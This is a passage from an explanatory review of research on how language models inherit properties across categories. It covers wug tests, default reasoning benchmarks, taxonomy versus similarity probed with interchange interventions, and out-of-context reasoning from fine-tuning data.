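Some of the wrong answers are deliberately similar to the right one. For "has striped patterns", the right answer is a zebra, and the wrong answers include a horse, a deer and a giraffe, as well as a randomly chosen bat. The best of the 22 models, GPT-J, scored at most 76% against similar animals, while even the weakest model scored 71% against random ones. These gaps also limit inheritance, because a model that doesn't associate stripes more with zebras than with horses has no basis for inferring that a wug has stripes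 from the fact that it is a zebra.

The researchers then added invented words to the pairs about animals. The average scores of the 22 models were:

| Version | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known animals | A beaver (gorilla) has a flat tail. | 67.1% |
| One invented word | A wug is a beaver (gorilla). Therefore, a wug has a flat tail. | 68.9% |
| Two invented words, competitor first | A dax is a gorilla. A wug is a beaver. Therefore, a wug (dax) has a flat tail. | 59.2% |
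| Two invented words, competitor second | The same sentences, but with the wug introduced before the dax. | 47.2% |

With one invented word, a model can succeed without binding the word to an animal. One context contains "beaver" and the other contains "gorilla", so an association between beavers and flat tails is enough. With two invented words, both contexts contain both animals and differ only in the last word before the property, so the model has to identify which animal that word refers to. The original paper reports 13,888 pairs of animals for these versions, and the follow-up reports 13,828.

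Averaged over both orders, the models scored about 53% with two invented words, barely better than guessing. The larger models that read text from left to right did especially badly when the competitor came second. GPT-J fell to about 24% on the items for which it had the animal knowledge. On a smaller sample, every GPT-3 model also scored below 50% in this order, including the largest, with 175 billion parameters. These models scored below chance because, rather than guessing, they tended to give the property to whichever invented word the prompt had introduced last. The same tendency raises the score when the competitor comes first, so some of the correct answers in that order probably didn't depend on knowledge about beavers.

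Inheritance can't explain all the correct answers with one invented word. When a model failed the pair about known animals, it still passed the corresponding pair with one invented word 41.3% of the time. For example, such a model prefers "A gorilla has a flat tail" to "A beaver has a flat tail", but attributes a flat tail to a wug when told that the wug is a beaver. By the test's measure, the model didn't know that beavers have flat tails, so it couldn't have used that fact to infer the wug's tail.

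### Worked examples and the shortcut they permit

These models received no instructions or examples, so they may have failed because nothing in the prompt indicated the task. In the 2024 follow-up, Misra and colleagues tested this explanation with 12 models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Eight were base models, and the other four were instruction-tuned versions of those. Each model saw between zero and six solved examples before the test item, with or without instructions. In one set of instructions, aliens had come to Earth with their own words for its animals, and the model's task was to help them learn about the animals.

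Solved examples create a new problem. If the first invented word is the right answer in every example, the model could learn to use the animals' properties or simply to choose the first word. The researchers turned this problem into a test by fixing the position of the right answer in the examples and varying it in the test items:

| Right answer in all the examples | Right answer in the test item | Answer from inheritance | Answer from position |
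|---|---|---|---|
| First word | First word | Correct | Correct |
| First word | Second word | Correct | Wrong |
| Second word | Second word | Correct | Correct |
| Second word | First word | Correct | Wrong |

A model that copies the position would score 100% on the first and third rows and 0% on the others. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so the average alone can't reveal the shortcut. If the researchers had used only the first and third rows, the model would have appeared to inherit properties perfectly.

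The experiment used 256 test pairs and ten sets of examples. The examples shared no animals, properties or invented words with the test items, so a model couldn't copy an answer from the examples.

With no examples, the base models performed at chance on average, even with instructions. When they had to complete a statement, as in the original test, their accuracy rose with each added example until it came close to their accuracy on known animals, which is about as high as one could expect. Most models also did well when the position in the examples pointed to the wrong word. So these models could make the inference, and the original test had underestimated their ability.

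The result was different when the researchers turned the same content into a question: "Which one of them has a flat tail?" GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B did much better when the right word was in the same position as the answers in the examples. When the wrong word was in that position, they sometimes fell below chance. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B occasionally favored that position too, but stayed well above chance.

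Misra and colleagues had predicted this difference because statements and questions require the model to produce different words. In a statement, it has to produce "has a flat tail", which doesn't appear in the two premises and so has no position in them. In a question, it has to produce "wug" or "dax", which both appear in the premises, so the simple rule "answer with the first invented word" fits all the examples. The prediction held in about 11 of 16 cases, counting each of the eight base models once with instructions and once without.

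The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The order of the steps also differs, since completing the statement requires going from the wug to beavers and then to their tails, whereas the question starts with the tail. An invented word's position can affect how models complete statements too, as GPT-J's preference for the last one showed. The researchers measured only the models' answers, so they couldn't observe which computation produced them.

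The four instruction-tuned models were above chance on both forms. One of them, OLMo-7B-Instruct, preferred the first invented word in the question form even when the second had been correct in every example. In that condition it did better on the test items where the first word was correct, contrary to the pattern in the examples, so its success on those items was not evidence that it had used the meaning of the words.

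So a correct answer about a wug may come from an association between two known words, from the position of the new word, or from inheritance. To identify inheritance, a test needs a competing word, both orders of the premises, and a check that the model knows the fact about the known animal. Without the competing word, researchers can easily misinterpret an improvement.

Researchers still use COMPS to test small models, for example in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) compares small language models that start training from visual information with ordinary ones. The visual start raised accuracy on items with one invented word in all nine configurations, by an average of 3.65 percentage points. On items with two invented words, the average gain was 0.15 points or less. The visual start probably strengthened associations such as that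 between beavers and flat tails, without improving the models' ability to bind a new word to its category.

### When a member is an exception

COMPS treats every category member as typical. But a flat tail is only a default property, so a model should withdraw it when the prompt describes an exception. Logicians call ordinary deduction monotonic, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. If $\Gamma$ and $\Delta$ are sets of statements and $\varphi$ is a conclusion, then

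$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \Delta \vdash \varphi$$

where $\vdash$ means "is enough to conclude". Default reasoning breaks this rule. "Beavers have flat tails" and "a wug is a beaver" support the conclusion that the wug has a flat tail, but those two statements together with "this wug lost its tail" do not.

A sentence like "beavers have flat tails" is a generic, a statement about a kind that allows for exceptions. *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), an early study of seven models, found that their responses to exceptions resembled people's. But most of the models didn't consistently keep agreeing with a generic such as "birds fly" after reading an irrelevant statement ("lions have manes") or even a supporting one ("owls fly"). A model may therefore change its answer for reasons unrelated to the exception.

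*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. One pattern, the penguin principle, gives priority to the more specific category. If birds fly, penguins don't, and Tweety is a penguin and therefore a bird, the model should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly. In another pattern, neither category is more specific. If Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, nothing follows about whether Nixon was a pacifist.

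Several of the leading models handled many of the patterns well, but most of the 28 models either didn't distinguish default conclusions from strict ones or treated generics as if they began with "all". Asking models to reason step by step lowered accuracy by about 11% on average among those that had scored above 75% without it, though the size of the change varied widely.

### Revising an answer during a conversation

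In these tests a model sees all the facts at once. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reveals them one at a time and asks the same question after each, to test whether models revise their answers. A program generates the conversations with invented names and works out the correct answers from formal rules. In the inheritance part, a fact about a more specific category overrides one about a more general category, and a fact about a separate branch of the hierarchy has no effect. If facts about equally specific categories conflict, the correct answer is "unknown".

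A conversation of this type might begin with three statements: beavers have flat tails, a wug is a kind of beaver, and a dax is a kind of wug. The question is then whether a dax has a flat tail.

| New fact | Correct answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Yes | Daxes inherit the tail through wugs. |
| Feps, another kind of beaver, don't have flat tails. | Yes | Daxes aren't feps. |
| Wugs don't have flat tails. | No | Wugs are more specific than beavers. |
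| Daxes have flat tails. | Yes | Daxes are more specific than wugs. |

All earlier facts still hold. To answer correctly after the last fact, a model has to restore a property it has just withdrawn.

The inheritance test consists of 600 generated conversations with 7,160 questions. Half the conversations used a single chain of categories and half used a branching tree, each in an easy and a hard version. The models had to reply with one word: "yes", "no" or "unknown". GPT-5.1 answered 93.0% of the questions correctly on easy chains and 70.5% on hard ones. It scored 96.6% on easy trees and 80.3% on hard ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 43.8% on hard chains and 39.7% on hard trees.

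The researchers also looked at questions that came right after a model had answered "yes". The table shows how often the model answered these correctly, depending on whether the new fact supported or defeated the property.

| Model | New fact supports the property | New fact defeats the property |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning on) | 97.3% | 90.8% |
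| GPT-5.1 | 95.8% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 85.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 97.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning off) | 91.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 25.5% |

Models that answered immediately failed to withdraw the property in more than a quarter of cases. Qwen3 scored 62.3% when it answered immediately and 90.8% when it reasoned first. Both rows are the same model, so its size and basic training can't explain the difference. By contrast, Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy, but they changed the prompt to get that reasoning, whereas Qwen3's developers had trained it to reason before answering. The tasks also differ, so comparing the two results can't establish when reasoning helps.

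Sadhu and colleagues interpret the gap between the two columns as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. A simpler possible explanation is that the models say "yes" too readily. The correct answer is always "yes" in the first column and never "yes" in the second, so a model that did this would show the same gap even if its earlier answer had no influence. Cases in which a model has just answered "no" and a new fact restores the property would help separate the two explanations, but the analysis leaves them out. It therefore also provides no separate score for restoring a property.

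When a negative fact concerned a separate branch, as with the feps, most of the models usually ignored it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer from "yes" to "no" 41% of the time, but every other model did so less than 10% of the time.

### A broken chain of rules

DERELAB also includes conversations about chains of general rules, such as "red objects are generally cubic" and "cubic objects are generally heavy". In these conversations, when a new fact defeated a conclusion the model had just accepted, GPT-5.1 gave the expected answer only 3.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini 20.3%. When asked separately how the new fact affected the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly said in 95.4% of cases that the fact weakened it. The researchers describe this as knowing the effect but not applying it.

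The answer key may account for part of this result. Suppose a wug is red, and the new fact is that it isn't cubic. That removes the reason for thinking it is heavy, but nothing implies that it is light. In the key, the conclusion counts as defeated and the correct answer is "no", although "unknown" would also be sensible. When the correct answer had changed by the end of a conversation, GPT-5-mini still gave its original answer only 2% of the time, so many of its errors may have been "unknown" rather than "yes". This is less of a concern for the inheritance scores, because there the new fact directly negates the property in question.

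### Do the invented names make it harder?

Sadhu and colleagues replaced the invented names with real ones, such as "mandolin", while keeping the rules and the order of the facts the same. On single chains and general rules, the change helped some models and hurt others. On trees, all seven models improved, by 2 to 24 percentage points. Gemma 4 12B improved the most, from 65.9% to 90.1%.

The researchers conclude that names have no reliable effect overall. But familiar names consistently improved results on trees, which require a model to track several branches at once. Unfamiliar names may make that harder. If so, a test with nonce words would underestimate how well a model handles exceptions among things it already knows. The scores with invented names are more relevant to a user who introduces several new terms in one prompt.

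## Whether category membership or similarity carries the property

Researchers study why a property passes from a category to its members by combining familiar categories with an invented property, as in "Birds are daxable. Are robins daxable?" Whoever answers may use a taxonomy, inferring that robins are daxable because they are birds, or may judge by how closely robins resemble birds in general.

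Both accounts lead to "yes" for robins, but they lead to different answers for penguins, which are birds but don't resemble most other birds, and for bats, which resemble birds in some ways but aren't birds. Psychologists debated the question long before language models existed. Much of the early evidence for Collins and Quillian's taxonomies came from how quickly people confirmed sentences like "Canaries breathe". Decades later, *Semantic Memory Redux* (Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, 2012) reported four more experiments on whether people store categories in hierarchies.

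### The similarity-coverage model

In 1990, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction*, proposed a model that uses both resemblance and categories. Suppose people learn that robins have sesamoid bones and then judge whether sparrows have them too. In the model, the conclusion is more convincing if robins are similar to sparrows. It is also more convincing if robins are good representatives of the smallest category that includes both, which here is birds. The second quantity is called coverage. If $P$ is the set of premise categories, $C$ the conclusion category and $G$ the smallest category that includes them all, then

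$$\text{strength} = \alpha\,\text{sim}(P, C) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{cov}(P, G), \qquad \text{cov}(P,G) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{p \in P}\,\text{sim}(p, g_i)$$

Here $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the examples of $G$ that come to mind, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. With several premises, $\text{sim}(P,C)$ is the similarity between the conclusion category and the premise closest to it.

Suppose a person rates the similarity of robins to sparrows at 0.9, to hawks and ducks at 0.6 each, and to penguins at 0.3. If these four are the birds that come to mind, coverage is the average of the four ratings, 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the argument from robins to sparrows has a strength of 0.75, and the argument from robins to penguins has a strength of 0.45.

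Coverage, which depends on a hierarchy of categories, explains some judgements that similarity alone does not. On average, psychology students find "Flies have X, therefore bees have X" more convincing than the same argument with the extra premise "Aardvarks have X". Flies are the closest premise to bees in both versions, so the similarity term is the same. But with aardvarks added, the smallest category that includes every creature in the argument is animals rather than insects, and flies and aardvarks together cover animals poorly.

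### Counting shared features

The psychologist Steven Sloman proposed a model without category levels. Every category is a list of features, and an argument is strong if the premise categories share many of the conclusion category's features. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, describe it as a small network that connects each feature $i$ to the new property X with a weight $w_i$. For each premise category $P$ with feature values $f_i(P)$, the weights change by

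$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + (1 - w_i)\,(1 - a_X(P))\,f_i(P)$$

where $a_X(P)$ is how strongly the network already predicts X for $P$. The strength of the conclusion is then

$$a_X(C) = \frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{F}(C)}{|\mathbf{F}(C)|^2}$$

where $\mathbf{F}(C)$ is the list of the conclusion category's feature values. All weights start at 0, so after a single premise each weight equals the premise's feature value. If features are simply present (1) or absent (0), the strength is the number of shared features divided by the number of features that the conclusion category has.

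For example, suppose that "birds" has five features: feathers, wings, a beak, laying eggs and flying. The premise is that birds have X.

| Conclusion category | Features | Shared with birds | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins | feathers, wings, beak, lays eggs, flies, sings | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| Penguins | feathers, wings, beak, lays eggs, swims, lives in the cold | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Bats | wings, flies, fur, gives milk, hunts at night | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

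The network never uses the fact that penguins are birds and bats are not. Bats score lowest only because they share the fewest features.

In 1998 Sloman found that people extend new properties from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins. As Rodriguez and colleagues recount, the participants agreed that robins and penguins were both birds. If they had relied only on category membership, they should have found the two conclusions equally strong. Sloman concluded that people might be computing similarity without using a stored taxonomy. But his experiments included no pairs like birds and bats, so they couldn't show whether similarity is enough without category membership.

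The feature model also fits ratings of arguments about mammals. With one adjustable parameter, its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, 0.97, 0.59, 0.83 and 0.77 on five data sets. According to Sloman and Wisniewski, it accounts for 11 of the 12 known patterns in such judgements, all but the one involving aardvarks.

These patterns weaken when people know a lot about the subject. In *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, Medin, Coley and colleagues describe a tree expert who was asked which of two diseases was more likely to affect all trees. He chose a disease of river birches because birches catch everything, so "if one gets it they all get it". On the next question he chose a disease of ginkgos, because ginkgos are so resistant that only a powerful disease could infect them. Neither answer depended on how typical the tree was. People can't use this kind of causal reasoning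 with an invented property like "daxable", so results from invented properties are a poor guide to properties like diseases.

### What language models do with "daxable"

Rodriguez and colleagues tested both accounts on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their categories came from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 kinds of objects that people had sorted into broader categories. After some adjustments, this gave 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, such as toys and dolls. For each category, they added an equal number of nonmembers, half the most similar to the category and half the least similar, which brought the total to 4,032 pairs. They turned each pair into a "daxable" question.

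They did this twice, using a different measure of similarity each time. The word-sense measure compares vectors that an older language model computed from text. Each sense of a word has its own vector. The other measure, SPoSE, comes from experiments in which people saw three things, such as a crow, a sparrow and a ship, and picked the odd one out. On the SPoSE measure, bees (0.92) are more similar to birds than penguins are (0.82), so a model that relied on this resemblance alone would be more likely to say that bees are daxable than that penguins are.

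The researchers turned the relative probability of "Yes" into three scores:

- Taxonomic sensitivity is the share of pairs for which the model prefers "Yes" for members and "No" for nonmembers.
- Property sensitivity is the same score after "are daxable" has become "have feps" in half of the questions.
- Mismatch sensitivity is the share of "No" answers when the premise and the question mention different properties.

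They also computed the rank correlation between the relative probability of "Yes" and the similarity of the two categories.

| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity, word-sense | Taxonomic sensitivity, SPoSE | Correlation, word-sense | Correlation, SPoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
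| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Guessing would give a taxonomic sensitivity of 0.5. Property sensitivity differed from taxonomic sensitivity by at most 0.01, so the choice of invented property hardly mattered. Mismatch sensitivity ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, so the models were not simply answering "Yes" to everything.

The correlations are weaker evidence for similarity than they appear. Members usually resemble their category more than nonmembers do, and half of the nonmembers were chosen to be as dissimilar as possible, so a model that followed the taxonomy perfectly and ignored resemblance would also show a positive correlation. The SPoSE measure adds to this effect because its vector for "bird" is the average of the vectors for individual birds.

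Separating the pairs by both membership and similarity avoids the problem. On average, the models largely preferred "Yes" for members, whether similar or not, and "No" for nonmembers. The only clear exception to the preference for "No" was Llama 3 8B, which on average preferred "Yes" for nonmembers that were similar on the SPoSE measure. Among both members and nonmembers, the probability of "Yes" was higher for similar pairs. So membership mostly determined which answer the models gave, and similarity affected how strongly they favoured it.

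The two columns for taxonomic sensitivity also show an effect of similarity. The members are the same in both, so the drop of 0.04 to 0.07 comes entirely from the nonmembers. Since they make up half the pairs, the models' accuracy on nonmembers must be about 8 to 14 percentage points lower when SPoSE selects them.

A model that prefers typical members may still be using the taxonomy. "Birds are daxable" is a generic, so a model could use the category link while treating penguins as a likely exception. It may also associate an unusual member too weakly with its category. Hot-air balloons count as vehicles in this data, but a model might not classify them that way. Sloman's participants had at least agreed that penguins are birds. Asking each model whether a hot-air balloon is a vehicle would check the same thing and help separate the explanations.

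### From robins back to birds

Category membership only goes one way, since every robin is a bird but not every bird is a robin. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore swapped the two nouns and asked whether birds are daxable given that robins are. After the swap, Gemma 2 2B changed its answer from "Yes" to "No" for 24% of the member pairs, Mistral for 37%, Llama for 38% and Gemma 2 9B for 49%.

Continuing to say "Yes" may not be a mistake, since what is true of robins is often true of birds. But the changed answers are evidence against pure resemblance, because a symmetric similarity score is the same in both directions and can't explain them. Sloman's measure does depend on direction, but with the feature lists above, it gives the argument from robins to birds a strength of 5/5, higher than the 0.83 in the original direction. The result also depends on the prompt's wording. Gemma 2 2B changed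 its answer for 55% of the pairs with a different prompt, instead of 24%.

### Swapping part of a model's state

Answers alone can't show what a model computes on the way to them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore used distributed alignment search, a method that tests a hypothesis about a model's internal steps by changing its activations, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. Their hypothesis was that somewhere between question and answer, the model computes a true-or-false value for "B is a kind of A". The method works as follows:

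1. Take two questions. In the base question, birds are daxable and the question is about orchids, so the right answer is "No". In the source question, toys are daxable and the question is about dolls, so the right answer is "Yes".
2. Run the model on both and record the activation at the same layer and position, $\mathbf{h}_b$ for the base and $\mathbf{h}_s$ for the source.
3. Rotate both vectors with a matrix $R$, which describes them along new axes without losing any information.
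4. Replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's, rotate the result back and let the model finish the base question.
5. Check the answer. If the replaced coordinates carry the value of "B is a kind of A", the model should now answer "Yes" about the orchids.

In symbols, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{h}' = R^{-1}\big[(1-\mathbf{m}) \odot R\,\mathbf{h}_b + \mathbf{m} \odot R\,\mathbf{h}_s\big]$$

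where the mask $\mathbf{m}$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each coordinate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The replaced coordinates form a subspace of the activation. In the original method, researchers had to find the size of the subspace by trial. The variant used here, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced, learns the mask together with the rotation.

The rotation matters because a model may spread one piece of information over many numbers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the value of interest is their sum. The base activation is (1, 3), with a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. The source activation is (6, 4), with a sum of 10 and a difference of 2. If we give the base the source's sum but keep the base's difference, we get (4, 6). Copying either number alone from the source would also change the difference.

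Nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method starts with an arbitrary one and adjusts it by gradient descent until the swaps change the answers as predicted. The researchers used 3,000 questions for this and tested on the rest. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that lead to the predicted answer. Swaps with no effect would still score about 0.5 on mixed pairs, because about half of the source questions have the same correct answer as the base.

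The swaps worked best at the last token of the second noun ("orchids" in the example), around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. They worked poorly at the first noun, which makes sense because these models process text from left to right and can't relate birds to orchids before they reach "orchids".

A trained intervention could also produce an effect unrelated to how the model normally works. To check for this, the researchers trained swaps to make the model favour the unrelated words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". These swaps always scored lower, so the method could not impose every pattern equally well.

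### Why the researchers call the two entangled

To find out whether the subspace carries category membership or similarity, the researchers trained and tested the swaps on different kinds of pairs. In one experiment, they trained only on similar members, such as eagles for birds, and dissimilar nonmembers, such as cabinets, where membership and similarity both predict the right answer. They then tested on dissimilar members, such as penguins, and similar nonmembers, such as bees, where the two predictions conflict. Scores dropped substantially in every model and at every position, so the learned swaps relied on similarity.

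That result is partly due to the training pairs, which did nothing to steer the search toward membership. The researchers therefore also trained on the full mixture, where only membership predicts every answer, and tested on the conflicting pairs. The table shows each model's best score across all locations.

| Model | Word-sense, mixed pairs | Word-sense, conflicting pairs | SPoSE, mixed pairs | SPoSE, conflicting pairs |
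|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The drop was small with the word-sense measure and 0.17 to 0.18 with SPoSE. The subspace's effect depended on similarity even though the search had targeted category membership. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models' representations.

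The models' own mistakes could produce much of this drop. Each score on mixed pairs is within 0.04 of the same model's taxonomic sensitivity, as expected if the swap transfers the model's classification, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the model wrongly classifies a hot-air balloon as not a vehicle. If the swap transfers that classification perfectly, the answer will be "No" and the swap will count as a failure. Similarity accounts for many of the models' mistakes, so these failures should be concentrated among the conflicting pairs. Scoring only questions that the model answers correctly would remove this effect.

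The experiment therefore supports the claim that the model's internal verdict already depends on similarity. It is weaker evidence that category membership and similarity can't be separated. A model might compute the two in different places and combine them before the layer where the swap works best. Each swap also changes the activation at only one layer and position, so it could miss a membership signal spread over several tokens.

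The subspace may not contain a verdict at all. It could instead hold the identities of both nouns. Swapping it would then replace birds and orchids with toys and dolls, later layers would compute the answer from those, and the score would be just as high. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, describes a similar case. One of its networks seemed to have a single representation of whether one word entails another, but this could be broken down into representations of the individual words.

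The swap may also create behaviour that doesn't normally occur, because it combines parts of two activations into a vector that the model might never compute from real text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this problem. The search also starts from a hypothesis, a strategy that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where", so it can't discover a computation that nobody has proposed. Repeating the search for a graded value, such as how closely B resembles A, and comparing the scores would test the rival account more directly.

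The researchers tested whether the subspace distinguishes "robins are birds" from "birds are robins". They took swaps that had successfully changed "No" to "Yes" and reversed the nouns in both questions. In Gemma 2 9B, swaps at the second noun still produced "Yes" in only 7% to 8% of cases, so its subspace depends strongly on direction, as a taxonomy would require. In Gemma 2 2B, they did so in 71% to 77% of cases, so the smaller model's subspace may encode little more than that the two nouns are related.

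### Changing the training data instead

Another way to test for causes is to change what a model learns. Using a framework they proposed in 2022, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger fine-tuned models to answer yes-or-no questions about properties, then examined how the models extended new properties. The models' preferences followed taxonomic information in the data. But the categories were real, so the researchers couldn't control what the models had already learned about them.

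Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, removed this uncertainty by inventing both the categories and the properties. They arranged eight invented things in a tree with three levels of grouping and gave each group two properties. They then trained existing models further on ordinary text mixed with sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly". No sentence named a group, so a model could discover the groups only from the properties their members shared.

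One further property, "chubbles bragely", occurred only with "bisder". The researchers measured whether the models extended it to "ruper", the other member of bisder's smallest group. For comparison, they used properties that had occurred only with things outside that group. If $P$ is the property of bisder, $C_1, \dots, C_6$ are the comparison properties and $E$ is ruper, the advantage of the shared group is

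$$\log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\log p(C_i \mid E)$$

averaged over 12 sentence patterns. In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the advantage was positive. When the researchers left the shared properties out of the training data, it disappeared. The shared properties therefore caused the difference, which is a firmer conclusion about origins than a swap inside a finished model can provide.

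The experiment doesn't distinguish taxonomy from similarity, because its groups are defined only by shared properties. Two members of the same smallest group share all six group properties, two that are together only in the next larger group share four, and all other pairs share two. Sloman's measure, applied to these six properties, gives strengths of 1, 0.67 and 0.33, so it also predicts that ruper will inherit from bisder. Distinguishing the accounts would require an invented thing that, like a penguin among birds, has few of its group's properties but is explicitly placed in the group by the training text.

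The models' activations did come to reflect the tree. Sobotka and colleagues grouped the eight things by the similarity of their activations and recovered the whole tree from OLMo 2 1B and nearly all of it from Pythia 160M. The grouping method always produces a balanced tree with two branches at each fork, so the evidence is the correct placement of the eight things, which the method did not find before the additional training. The similarities between a model's activations can therefore reflect a hierarchy even when the model has learned only which properties occur with which words.

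These groups also guided inferences about properties that appeared only in the prompt. The researchers trained OLMo 2 1B and the larger Pythia 1B on the shared properties alone, then introduced new properties in the prompt. After a few repetitions, the models extended a new property more readily to a member of the same learned group. When the prompt implied different groups, the models followed it more as examples accumulated.

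## Properties inferred from training data, and when they change behaviour

Besides groupings like that of "bisder" and "ruper", training data can teach a model a very specific property of a term that no single document states. Suppose a thousand documents each give the distance from a known city to the same city, identified only by a code. Together, they determine where the coded city is. A model that can name the city with none of those documents in its prompt is doing out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts spread over the training data.

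### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran this experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They called Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned the model on examples such as a distance of 16,900 km between City 50337 and Sydney. The examples determine the answer in these steps, whether or not the model follows them:

1. The distance to Sydney places the city somewhere on a circle around Sydney.
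2. The distance to another known city gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points at most.
3. A third distance usually rules out one of the two points.
4. Knowledge of geography from earlier training connects the remaining point with the name "Paris".

The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no single example came close to giving the answer. The researchers also added noise to the distances so the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

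Researchers trained ten copies of GPT-3.5, each on 25,225 examples about five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) that were identified only by codes. The examples contained only distances and directions. When asked which city a code stood for, the models were right 56% of the time on average. When asked about local food, with the other options taken from neighbouring countries, they put 57% of their probability on the right answer. That question requires linking the code to a country and the country to its food, and the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

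A model might often answer "Paris" regardless of the question. To account for this, the researchers asked the same questions about the other codes and measured how often the model still gave the original answer. The models consistently did better than this baseline.

Four more tasks tested other kinds of hidden information:

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
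|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single tosses of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the models' probabilities distinguished a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 cases |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, such as x + 14, but weak on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions without names | Which two of five functions produced them | Poor, though better than the baseline |
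| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden values, each 0 or 1, is odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value, on average |

Telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses, so the models must have combined information from many examples. The mixture task left out names because a name like "City 50337" might give a model something to associate what it learns with. The models performed poorly without names, but they could still report something about functions that had no label in the data.

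The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned, again without step-by-step reasoning. It almost completely failed on the city, coin and parity tasks. The fine-tuned models therefore probably formed their answers during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the puzzle when asked. The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, but going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt had hardly helped.

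GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Both models are now several generations old, so we can't use their success rates to estimate what current models can do. But the experiment still shows that a model can learn a fact even when every explicit statement of it has been deleted from the training data.

### Matching behaviour to a chatbot's name

In the city experiment, the model inferred a hidden fact from many observations. Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits an observation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can do this when the possible explanations appeared only in its training data.

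The researchers used three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only "yes" or "no" and always picks the wrong one, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. For each chatbot, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers that described its behaviour. They checked that none of the answers demonstrated the behaviour, so no German reply appeared next to the name "Pangolin".

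In the first experiment, researchers gave the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies followed one chatbot's pattern, then asked what it was called and how it behaved. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It also did so 49% of the time with no examples, so only the increase is evidence of abduction. The next most frequent chatbot name appeared in less than 1% of the answers.

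This result didn't hold for the other two chatbots. GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing Axolotl's replies than before, and GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify any of the three. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. Imran and colleagues point out that "Axolotl" and "Albatross" have more tokens than "Pangolin", which may make them harder to produce. But the number of tokens in a name can't explain why GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the others'.

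The second experiment tested whether a description makes a behaviour easier to learn. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. The version already trained on the descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while a version without that training needed all seven. There was no significant difference for GPT-4o mini.

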